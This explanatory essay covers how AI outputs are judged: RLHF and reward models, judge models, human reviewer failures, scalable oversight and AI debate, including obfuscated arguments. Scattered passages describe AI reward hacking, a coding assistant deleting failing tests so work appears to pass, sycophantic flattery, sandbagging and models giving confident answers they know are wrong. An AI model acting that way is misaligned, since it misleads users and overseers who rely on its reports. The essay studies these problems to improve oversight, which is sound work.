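# Who judges AI outputs: debate and other ways to oversee AI without a trusted referee

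## How AI systems are trained on verdicts

AI oversight means checking what an AI system does and correcting it when it goes wrong. Developers do this during training, before release and for as long as people use the system. At every stage, a referee, or judge, has to decide whether an output is good enough, and training or release then relies on that verdict. The judge may be a person, a committee, a second AI model or a short program that runs a test.

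Most of these systems are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to continue a passage piece by piece. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows what such a model does before anyone has judged its answers. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida and an internet gambling law, along with fragments of a web page. The name is correct, but few people would accept the full output as an answer.

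Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way of turning a language model into an assistant. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) credits Paul Christiano and colleagues with pioneering it in 2017, when they trained Atari game players and simulated robots on people's choices between pairs of behaviours. OpenAI's InstructGPT established the usual three-stage process for language models in 2022, and ChatGPT made it famous.

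### From one preference to a reward

Suppose a user asks a model to explain opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative a person gives up when making a choice. The developers have first trained the model on questions paired with good answers, so it replies in the right form. They then have it write two replies. Reply A defines the term and gives the example of a student who gives up an hour's wages to study. Reply B is longer and has no example. A paid annotator reads both and picks A.

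Developers usually train the AI only on the annotator's choice between two replies. Some early projects asked for a grade on an eight-point scale, but they still reduced it to "chosen" and "rejected" before using it. The chosen reply may still be incorrect because, as Lambert points out, both replies may be wrong, in which case the annotator has picked the less bad one.

Reinforcement learning needs a number for every answer the model tries out, and it tries far more than people could read. Developers therefore train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. The point, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, is to need less human feedback while keeping the reward tied to human preferences. The reward model reads a question and an answer and returns a score, r. The standard formula, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback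 via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out, turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(a person prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the gap is 1 and the predicted probability is 73%. The annotator chose A, so the training penalty is small, −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. Had the annotator chosen B, the penalty would have been −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, and training would have changed the two scores much more. The predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding ten to every score would change none of them, and a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself. Developers repeat this over a large set of comparisons, and they can get more comparisons from the annotators' time by having them rank several answers at once. InstructGPT's annotators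 ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

In the last stage, the policy (the usual name for the model under training) writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers normally subtract a penalty from the score, equal to λ times a measure of how far the policy's word probabilities have drifted from those of the model it started as. A larger λ keeps the policy closer to that starting model. People no longer need to read the answers, but the annotator's choice of A still slightly influences the reward model's scores, even on subjects the annotator never saw.

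How reliable those scores are depends on the human choices behind them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistics paper that shares its title with Lambert's book, treats human preferences as noisy, partial observations of a hidden quality, made by people who differ from one another. The reward model estimates that quality, and the policy is trained on the estimate, including its errors. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Lambert's examples include long, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful than short ones, and strings of rare words that happen to raise the score.

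Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, showed this effect in a 2022 experiment. Its researchers split a set of preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and tracked its scores on both. The scores rose together at first, but after roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second. Because both reward models were trained on the same pool of human choices, the test could detect only errors specific to one model. It would have missed any mistake that the annotators made consistently, since that mistake would have been in both halves of the data.

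Flattery may be a mistake of that kind. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o so agreeable that it praised a user who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet". Lambert notes that preference data can reinforce such behaviour when it gives too much weight to being supportive and too little to being accurate.

### Verdicts before release and in use

Developers use verdicts on a model's behaviour both during training and afterwards. Jacob Steinhardt, co-founder of the oversight organisation Transluce, writes in *Oversight assistants turning compute into understanding* that people currently label behaviour as good or bad during training, sometimes with the help of chat assistants, and that researchers then test the finished model for unwanted behaviour. Those tests inform the decision to release the model. For instance, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes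 the company's evaluations before deployment and concludes that the model showed no new concerning alignment properties, which required someone to decide what counts as concerning.

Once a model is in use, verdicts come from monitoring. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, list three ways for Google DeepMind to detect misuse: classifiers that output a probability of harm, methods that use the model's internal activations, and people who audit content. A developer may also block whole kinds of work. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the model has safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

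The harm a bad verdict does depends on the stage. A monitor's mistake lets through one harmful output or blocks one harmless request, while an annotator who makes the same mistake a thousand times teaches the model a habit. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write that oversight across training, evaluation and deployment today "bottoms out in human judgement", and that errors people make under time pressure end up in the system.

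### Judge models

Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a verdict from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. Many developers therefore use a judge model, an AI model that scores another model's outputs in place of a human referee. A judge model needs no special training. One widely copied prompt contains a question and two answers, with instructions to write a short comparison and then choose A, B or a tie. It also includes instructions to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants.

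Judge models can supply the training reward directly. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a run on about 117,000 user instructions in which a judge graded every answer from the model being trained. The reward was the judge's expected score, so a judge that put 60% probability on a 7 and 40% on an 8 would give 7.4. The judges reasoned at length before scoring, and hosting them took as many machines as training the model did.

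When a model compares answers in place of people, human verdicts still shape the training, but they come earlier and each one covers many more cases. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles. A model then picks the better of two answers according to a principle from the list, and training proceeds as in ordinary RLHF. Somebody also decided that the model applied the principles well enough.

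Rubrics apply the same idea to individual prompts. Lambert reproduces a ten-item rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. A grader can check by counting whether the answer names exactly five artefacts, but another item, whether it "conveys a sense of intrigue and mystery", is as much a matter of opinion as the original question was.

Judge models also make errors. Researchers have found that they are inconsistent and tend to favour their own answers over those of other models. Lambert's rule of thumb is that AI preference data is less noisy than human preference data but more biased. Bias is a more serious problem for training, because random errors partly cancel out over many comparisons, while a steady bias pushes the policy in the same wrong direction every time.

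### Opinions and facts

A verdict can be based on a person's opinion, another model's evaluation, or a fact that someone can look up or establish with a test. A reward model's score is a model's evaluation, although it is derived from human opinions.

A judge can only offer an opinion on the explanation of opportunity cost. Lambert contrasts this with a request for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The answer is 77, and a few lines of code can extract the final number from the model's reply, compare it with 77 and return a reward of 1 or 0. This question has a ground truth, meaning a correct answer that doesn't depend on anyone's verdict. Coding tasks can also be checked, but many different programs may be right, so developers run the code on inputs for which they know the correct output. Lambert's tests for a function that returns Fibonacci numbers check that input 0 gives 0, input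 1 gives 1 and input 10 gives 55.

A test result is a fact, but sometimes a narrower one than people want. A function that only stored those three outputs would pass all three tests and fail on nearly every other input. Reward hacking is therefore possible here too, but the remedy is simpler because the developers can add more inputs.

Many verdicts mix fact and opinion. In one experiment in *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026), the training questions had known answers, but a judge model decided whether each free-form reply matched them. Replies it marked correct earned a reward of 1, and all others earned 0. According to the paper, less capable judges may mark very long wrong answers as correct, and the model being trained then learns to exploit this. The known answers can also be wrong. Shi and colleagues required labels to be at least 90% accurate when they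 assembled test questions for oversight, a sensible threshold that still allows up to one label in ten to be wrong.

### What a trusted referee needs

A trusted referee is accurate enough for the purpose, cannot be swayed by the system it judges, and is available whenever training or release requires a verdict.

When a family has a house built, the owner visits the site every day and has no reason to go easy on the builder, but cannot tell a sound beam from a cracked one. The owner's judgment fails only on accuracy. The site manager knows beams and is also there every day, but depends on the builder for the next job, so the builder can sway the verdict. An independent engineer knows beams and owes the builder nothing, but can visit only twice a year, and by then plaster covers the beams.

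The same gaps appear with AI systems. On accuracy, committees of three people were right on 62.5% of the 3,957 items that Shi and colleagues collected, though the researchers deliberately chose tasks on which both people and models make mistakes. A model can influence the referee without intending to, because training favours whatever the referee rewards, including flattery. Shah and colleagues consider a worse case, in which a model gives confident answers that survive human scrutiny even though it knows they are wrong. On availability, the run with 117,000 instructions generated eight answers to each, so one pass needs 936,000 verdicts, which would cost $936,000 at a dollar each or $9,360 at a cent each.

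Making a referee better in one way often makes it worse in another. A reward model can score answers at any hour, but the policy being trained can probe its flaws over a million attempts. A panel of specialists is harder to fool but could not read a million answers.

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people correctly supervise AI systems on tasks they could not judge unaided. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) frames the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. A common approach is to use AI to help people evaluate AI, as the alignment researcher Jan Leike describes in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. One such method is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge.

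### Producing and checking

A referee can be less capable than the system it judges if checking an answer is easier than producing one. For example, suppose the task is to find two smaller whole numbers that multiply to give 8,633. Dividing by each prime in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) takes 24 attempts, because the first one that works is 89. Checking the answer 89 × 97 takes one multiplication, and the checker doesn't need to know or trust whoever found it. The difference in effort grows quickly as the numbers get longer.

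RLHF relies on a looser version of the same gap. Lambert describes a core intuition behind preference data: telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, for both people and AI models. Steinhardt sees the gap in much of oversight. For example, it is hard to find a case in which a coding assistant inserts malware into a user's program, but comparatively easy to recognise the malware once such a case is found.

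Some tasks lack this gap. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and got two competent poems. A reader can compare them in a minute, but no fact determines which is better. Other tasks have a right answer, but confirming it takes as much work as finding it. For example, a reviewer has to read a court case to check a long summary of it for omissions. One working attack disproves the claim that a program has no security flaws, but a reviewer who finds none can't tell whether the program is safe or they missed a flaw.

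## Steinhardt's argument that human judgment is the bottleneck

A reviewer who finds no security flaw in a program may have missed one, and Jacob Steinhardt expects this problem to become more common in AI oversight. In an early-2026 post, he argues that errors in AI systems' work are getting harder for people to find, and that ordinary chatbots won't help enough in time. He therefore calls for oversight assistants, AI systems specially trained to help people find out what another model does and why.

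### The premises

Steinhardt begins by observing that people still do most of the overseeing, both during training and in later tests. Even when a judge model scores every answer in a training run, a person has to decide whether the judge model is good enough. People who can't recognize a certain kind of error also can't tell when the judge model misses it.

Steinhardt's next premise is that errors become harder to detect as AI systems improve, because their behaviour grows more complex, reward hacking makes human labels unreliable, and models may recognise when someone is testing them. Jan Leike similarly argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that AI progress lets models do harder tasks but doesn't let people reliably evaluate harder ones. Leike expects RLHF to start failing roughly when models can do tasks too hard for people to reliably evaluate.

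Undetected errors can become more common even as errors overall become rarer. Suppose a system gets 10% of its answers wrong and reviewers catch nine in ten of those errors, so 1% of all answers are undetected errors. A later version gets only 2% wrong, but its errors are subtler and reviewers catch four in ten, so undetected errors rise to 1.2% of all answers. Such a rise occurs only if the fraction of errors that reviewers miss grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. Here that fraction grew sixfold, from 10% to 60%, while the error rate fell fivefold.

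Chatbots already help people check AI outputs, but Steinhardt expects this help to fall short because an off-the-shelf chatbot will be better than people at oversight only once AI is better than people in general, and developers will need stronger oversight before then. Capabilities are also uneven, so a model may do a task well and still be poor at helping a person check it. But a general model could also turn out to be better at checking some kinds of work than at doing them, in which case useful help would come earlier than Steinhardt expects.

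Steinhardt left for a later post the difficult question of how anyone can evaluate an oversight assistant if human judgment is itself unreliable. Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* partly addresses this with a plan to train the assistant to predict the results of experiments on another model, because running an experiment supplies the right answer. However, someone first has to turn a question into an experiment. For example, to test for sandbagging (underperforming on purpose), a program compares a model's work with and without a notice that it is in a safety evaluation, and looks for a gap of more than 1.5 points on a ten-point scale. People would still rate whether such programs capture what the user wanted to know. Steinhardt (2026), in a September talk titled *Oversight Foundation Models*, reported first results from assistants with up to 1.1 trillion parameters.

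### Too few verdicts

Human judgment can limit oversight because it is scarce, because it is wrong, or because models learn to exploit it during training. These problems need different remedies.

The shortage is easiest to see with agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks in many steps. Steinhardt notes that a single collection of agent transcripts can contain 400 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly 300 million words. A person would need ten years just to read them at 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year.

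Hiring more reviewers helps, but careful review may become more expensive as AI improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on keeping human reviewers vigilant. When errors are rare, reviewers spend nearly all their effort on correct outputs, and the pay needed to keep them attentive rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable.

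Suppose a reviewer values the effort of reading one output carefully at $1, and the employer pays a bonus for each genuine error found. To cover that effort, the bonus must be $10 if one output in ten contains an error, and $1,000 if one in a thousand does. The employer could instead pay for every output read, but would then struggle to tell careful readers from people who approve everything, because at that error rate both would be right at least 999 times out of 1,000.

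### Wrong verdicts

Even a careful reviewer may have a false picture of what the AI did. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* treats this as a central difficulty in supervising systems that outperform people. For example, a coding assistant that cannot fix a bug might delete the test that exposes it. The user sees that every remaining test passes, believes the program works, and approves. A developer who took the approval at face value would train the assistant to delete tests, but one who knew what the user believed would conclude that the user wanted a working program.

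The paper proposes modelling evaluators' beliefs so that developers can interpret feedback in this second way. It also identifies when the feedback remains ambiguous, and suggests a looser method for when nobody has a precise account of what the evaluator believed. The developer still needs some idea of where the evaluator went wrong, which is hard to get if the developer has missed the same error.

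A randomised experiment with physicians and medical students shows that people also miss errors they have the skill to catch. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Eleven were experienced physicians, 19 were residents and 18 were final-year medical students. An AI system recommended a classification for each recording, and the researchers told all participants that it had been 96% accurate in validation.

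The researchers then made the recommendations less accurate over four blocks of ten recordings, with the AI right 90%, 60%, 50% and finally 0% of the time. Half the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half classified the recording first and could revise their answer after seeing the recommendation. The researchers expected that classifying first would help people notice and override bad advice.

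In the first block, participants were right 81% of the time and would have done better by always agreeing with the AI. In the last block, every AI recommendation was wrong, and participants were right 58% of the time. Because there were only two possible answers, they agreed with the AI's wrong recommendation the other 42% of the time. A participant who noticed that the AI was always wrong in that block could have scored 100% by choosing the opposite answer each time.

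Classifying each sound before seeing the AI's recommendation did not help participants. In the last block, those who did so had a final accuracy of 52%, against 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. Their unaided accuracy had not fallen significantly over the four blocks, but from the second block onwards people did worse with the AI than without it. Only six of the 48 participants said afterwards that they had noticed the AI getting worse, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

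Schlicker and colleagues tentatively explain why people would abandon a judgment they had already made. Among participants who classified first, confidence in their own initial answers had dropped significantly by the third block, while trust in the AI did not drop significantly until the fourth. When the AI disagreed with them, some participants may have doubted themselves before they doubted a system with a 96% record.

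The figures for the last block are the least reliable because there the researchers also paired each sound with the picture from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong. The drop may therefore reflect confusion as well as deference. The blocks always came in the same order, and a real system would probably not go from 90% to 0% within 40 cases. Doctors in a clinic would also know more about the patient, though they would have less time.

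The trial matters to Steinhardt's argument mainly because the AI did so little to persuade the physicians. It gave a one-word recommendation without reasons, and nobody had trained it to win their approval. The errors did not have to be subtle either, since participants working alone were as accurate at the end as at the beginning. Wrong verdicts can therefore become common well before AI systems are too advanced for humans to understand.

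### Overseers who lose practice

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that reviewers get worse with experience when they oversee AI agents. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983: the more a machine does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails.

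With agents, the user sets the task and also approves the steps. An agent may ask for permission so often that the user stops reading the requests closely. According to studies that Mitchell and colleagues review, experienced software developers also take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do and assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests.

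This is a position paper with no new data, and the evidence it collects is uneven. Research on other kinds of automation supports the claim that people who only monitor a system lose track of what it is doing. The case for lasting harm from AI agents in particular relies more on self-reports and early findings, such as reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. To the objection that users will adapt, as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as the plan develops. That is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

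They propose having users record their own view before they see the agent's, which is close to what failed in the physician trial. Other proposals rely less on the reviewer's alertness. An organisation can bar people from approving work that they benefit from, or plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many the reviewer catches. Steinhardt's second premise needs a measure of how well people detect mistakes, and planted errors would provide one, but only for the kinds of mistake that someone knows how to plant.

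### Verdicts that training learns to exploit

Occasional wrong verdicts would do limited harm if they were random. But training and selection make these errors worse because both favor whatever the judge rates highest.

Suppose a model answers a difficult question, and 1 in 100 of its answers is wrong but very convincing. A judge who reads a single answer has a 1% chance of meeting one of these. Now the developers try to improve quality by having the model write 100 answers and letting the judge keep the best. If the answers are independent, the chance that all 100 avoid the convincing error is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The chance that at least one contains it is

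1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

If the judge rates such answers above all others, the judge will choose a wrong answer 63% of the time. The developers have only searched harder, without changing the model or the judge.

A better judge reduces the risk, but more search brings it back. Imagine a judge who sees through nine out of ten of these errors, so that only 1 answer in 1,000 is both wrong and convincing:

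| Answers the judge compares | Chance of a convincing error at 1 in 100 | Chance at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

Making the judge ten times harder to fool protects against about ten times as much search. Adding more judges of the same kind doesn't help if the same answers fool them all.

The 63% figure assumes that the judge prefers convincing errors to correct answers, which may not hold. If the judge found all 100 answers equally good and picked one at random, the error rate would still be 1%. A preference for wrong answers is plausible when a wrong answer can be simpler or more confident than a correct one can be, and less plausible when the judge can check each step.

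The assumption of independence also matters, because a model tends to repeat the same mistake on some questions and never make it on others. Suppose 10% of the answers to one question in ten are convincing errors, and none of the answers to the rest are. The average is still 1 in 100, but a search over 100 answers now finds a convincing error on only about 10% of questions, though it finds one on those almost every time.

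Reinforcement learning makes the effect last, because developers reward the answer the judge chose and the model becomes more likely to write others like it. If one round of training raises the rate of convincing errors from 1 to 2 in 100 answers, the chance that at least one of the next 100 answers contains such an error rises from 63% to 87%.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) applies this reasoning to plans for AI agents to do alignment research, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. Under optimisation pressure, the agents' remaining mistakes would be concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The paper adds that the agents may make errors that no human researcher would make and rely on arguments that people cannot evaluate. Since many agents share the same weights and training data, their outputs may be more correlated than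 the work of different people. Agreement among ten agents would then be much weaker evidence than agreement among ten human researchers.

Mitchell and colleagues describe how tired users could start the same process in products already in use. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent succeeded. If tired users approve any plan that is fluent and easy to skim, training on their approvals will favour such plans, which then make it easier to approve without thinking. In the paper's words, "The human rater can become the exploitable part of the reward channel." Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and have not measured it. It could happen without any developer intending it, because it needs only a gap between what users approve and what they would approve after a proper look.

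### Expensive or impossible

Steinhardt's second premise is that errors get harder to detect, but this could simply mean that detecting them takes longer. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that discussions of scalable oversight often miss this distinction. In the cases the post considers most central, people would eventually understand any particular AI action if they spent long enough on it, but they don't have time to do that for every action.

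When an AI fixes a bug in a large program, a reviewer may have to understand the surrounding code, the tests the AI added and the record of what it did to judge the fix properly. This is ordinary work, but it could take a day. The post compares it to developing jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Researchers can develop them, but each one takes so long that they can't produce a new batch every time the model changes.

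If time is the real constraint, developers could buy fewer but better verdicts. The $936,000 that human verdicts would cost in the training run described earlier would also buy 936 verdicts at $1,000 each, enough to pay an expert for many hours of work on a single answer. Whether 936 verdicts are enough depends on sample efficiency, which is how much a model learns from each verdict. The post suggests that very capable models may need far fewer verdicts, in which case a small number of expensive ones could be the best choice, but it leaves the question open. A commenter cited a paper that found larger reinforcement learning models more sample-efficient, though it studied several agents learning together.

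Fewer, better verdicts could also make exploitation harder. A careful expert is harder to fool, and a model that learns directly from 936 verdicts has few chances to discover what the expert misses. The benefit shrinks if developers train a reward model on the 936 verdicts and then let the policy try a million answers against it, because the search is then as wide as before and the reward model has learned from much less data.

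The author acknowledges that this reply has limits. Some actions could be so subtle that checking them properly would cost more than the whole AI project, which is no better in practice than being unable to check them. The author expects such actions to be rare among the first AI systems powerful enough to transform society, which may not be much smarter than people. Speed can also matter, because an agent that has to wait a day for approval of a risky step gets little done.

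More time also helps only if the reviewer knows when to use it. Participants in the physician trial could replay each recording as often as they liked, and the AI still lowered their accuracy. An expert with a whole day would probably do better, but a developer would want to test that before relying on it.

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer RLHF, seems to see better verdicts as a way to gain time. In *Paul Christiano*, the introduction to a November interview, Patel (2026) reports Christiano's view that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. Christiano also thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. On that view, Steinhardt is right that human verdicts will eventually stop being enough, and the disagreement is over how many model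 generations remain before that happens.

### People and AI make different mistakes

Another reply accepts that errors are getting harder to detect but disputes the premise that ordinary AI help will come too late. *Human-AI Complementarity* argues that people and AI systems have different strengths, so together they could judge better than either alone. This could work without a superhuman AI assistant, as long as the assistant is right often enough where people go wrong and people make up for its weaknesses elsewhere, above all in judging what people want.

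Shi and colleagues tested the idea on the oversight questions described earlier. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people and compared the three-person committees with AI models, including a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions and the committees on 62.5%, but they often got different questions right. Only the committees were right on 12.7% of the questions, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 78.0%, because both were wrong on the other 22%.

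Pairing an AI model with a human committee had more potential than pairing it with a second model. Always choosing the better answer from Sonnet and Google's Gemini would have given 74.9% accuracy, compared with 78% to 79% for either model paired with the committee. The models shared more errors with each other than with the committee. This is a reason to keep people involved even when they are no more accurate than the AI.

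This benefit is hard to get. In one method, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with short reasons, in random order, and people chose between them. Their overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. It rose on the questions that Sonnet got right by itself, but fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on those it got wrong. In another method, Gemini split each question into smaller parts, and people reviewed or supplied the answers. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but on the questions that Gemini got wrong it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

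People with AI help also did worse at recognising when an AI agent's plan was unsafe, a task close to an overseer's job. Unaided committees recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% for committees with Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9% for those with Gemini's. These comparisons were observational, so differences between the groups of raters may explain part of the drop. The raters were also online workers, who might be easier to sway than specialists. But the AI's errors also swayed participants in the heart-sound trial, all of whom had reached at least the final year of medical school, and the researchers found that experience did not affect the results.

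Shi and colleagues also had people answer without AI help and used a program to choose between the human's answer and the AI's on each question. Across 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and ways of pairing people with models, even the best rule for each combination was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than always using the more accurate source. The rules relied on stated or estimated confidence, which was a weak guide to who was right. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a correct answer than for an incorrect one about 73% of the time, and Gemini's was higher 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

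## Debate: how two opposed AI systems can help a weak judge

In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and each tries to show the judge mistakes in the other's case, so the judge has more to go on than how confident each one sounds. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot judge directly. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they said researchers would have to test in each setting.

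### The game

The players are two AI systems, usually copies of one model, called Alice and Bob. A game has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to choose whoever said the most useful true thing.
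5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, so neither debater can profit by helping the other.

Developers train both debaters on these rewards. As in RLHF, a reward model can judge most of the debates in place of people. After training, the developers can ask for an answer without running a debate.

Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express passport takes only two weeks. A judge who decided after the opening answers would have missed the passport problem, and one who decided after Alice's objection, the express service. The debate should therefore continue until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind, even if the judge felt sure earlier.

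Alice and Bob leave out most of what matters to the choice, such as the beaches and the weather in February. Each debater has to answer the point just made. If Alice responded to Bali by suggesting Hawaii, she would lose, because she would be conceding that Bali is better than Alaska. All possible points and counterpoints form an enormous tree, and a debate follows one path through it. The path is good evidence about the whole tree only if both debaters choose their strongest move each time. In the same way, an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is probably better by watching them play, without being able to evaluate their moves.

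### Finding one wrong number in 1,024

Suppose a company wants to know the total of its 1,024 invoices, but the judge has time to look up only one. The true total is $512,000. One AI system, Alice, claims it is $512,100 because it counted invoice 700 as $400 instead of $300. A second AI system, Bob, says Alice's total is wrong.

Alice must now give a subtotal for each half of the list, and the judge checks that the two add up to $512,100. If they do, at least one of them is wrong, since two correct subtotals would give the correct total. Bob picks the half with the error, Alice splits that half in two, and they continue until one invoice is left:

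| Invoices in dispute | Alice's figure | True figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,024 | $512,100 | $512,000 |
| 513 to 1,024 | $262,100 | $262,000 |
| 513 to 768 | $130,100 | $130,000 |
| … | … | … |
| 700 only | $400 | $300 |

Bob makes ten choices, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves one. The judge looks up invoice 700, sees $300 and rules for Bob. Alice could have moved the extra $100 to a different invoice but could not have got rid of it, because each new pair of subtotals had to add up to a figure she had already given.

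If Alice had claimed the correct total, Bob could still have challenged it. But Alice could then have given correct subtotals at every step, and the last invoice would have matched her figure. Alice's best opening move is therefore to tell the truth.

The judge has to check ten additions and one invoice correctly. With about a million invoices, the judge would have to check only twenty additions. The judge must also see the real invoice. Irving and colleagues point out that debate fails if the debaters can fake what the judge sees at the end, just as two people cannot usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody shows the coin.

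Alice's early commitment to a figure also matters. In the paper's small test with images of handwritten digits, the honest player won 89% of games when the liar had to name a false answer at the start, and 74% when the liar could change its answer during the game.

### What the theorem proves

Irving and colleagues generalise the invoice trick using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, the usual definition of a feasible computation. The number of steps such a program takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square.

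Such a judge can settle the problems in a class called P by itself. If one adviser gives the judge an answer with supporting evidence, the judge can settle problems in NP, where every "yes" answer has a proof short enough to check. For example, the factors 89 and 97 prove that 8,633 is not prime.

With two debaters, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. For example, a computer could count the prime numbers with at most a hundred digits by testing every number in turn. It would need to remember only the current number and the count so far, but it would never finish in practice. In a debate, Alice states the count for the whole range and for each half, Bob picks a half whose count he says is wrong, and they repeat this on that half. After 333 halvings, the judge tests a single number.

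The theorem holds because the back-and-forth of debate matches the logical form of PSPACE problems. Let H be the judge's verdict on a question q after the debaters' statements x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on. Alice can win if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = yes.

Alice can win if she has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on, until the judge agrees with her. With a single adviser, this chain stops after Alice's first statement, which gives NP. By a standard result, alternating chains of polynomial length can express every problem in PSPACE.

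The comparison with NP understates what a single adviser can do, because it assumes that the adviser submits one written argument and takes no questions. A judge who can ask a single adviser random questions can also settle every PSPACE problem, by a 1992 theorem that *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) cites as background. That paper develops single-adviser methods for computations that can consult an outside source of answers, which is how researchers in this field represent human judgment.

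The theorem about debate also assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and do not expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They take it as a sign that the judge need not limit the system. They are less sure about questions whose parts combine in more complicated ways than adding up invoices. In a medical diagnosis, for example, one symptom may change the meaning of another. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) similarly concedes that although a two-player game such as Go can serve as a debate about who wins it, few real problems come in that form.

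### When nobody can find the flaw

In the invoice example, Bob always knew which half was wrong. Suppose instead that each of the 1,024 entries takes hours to work out. Both debaters conclude from the bank's records that Alice's total is $100 too high, but neither knows which entry is wrong.

Bob can now only guess which half contains the error. Each guess has a one-half chance of being right, so Bob reaches the incorrect entry with probability (1/2)^10, or 1/1,024. Otherwise, the judge checks a correct entry and rules for Alice. Alice therefore wins 99.9% of the time with a total that both debaters know is false, and training rewards Alice for it.

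An argument like this, with a flaw that neither debater can locate, is called an obfuscated argument. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020 in *Debate update*. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that it arose naturally in earlier experiments. They illustrate it with prime numbers. A fast test can show that a large number is not prime without finding any of its factors. Alice claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that one of them does, but finding it means factoring the number, which is so hard that RSA encryption relies on the difficulty.

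The judge cannot solve this by siding with Bob whenever Bob says there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could then defeat any long, correct argument by saying the same thing. In both cases the judge sees a long argument and an opponent who calls it wrong but cannot say where. The honest side can resolve this if it can convince the judge that a capable opponent would have found any flaw. That works for ordinary addition, but according to *Debate update*, it can fail even when the honest debater is right, for example because the debater relies on an intuition from many past cases that it cannot explain to the judge.

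### Writing out every step

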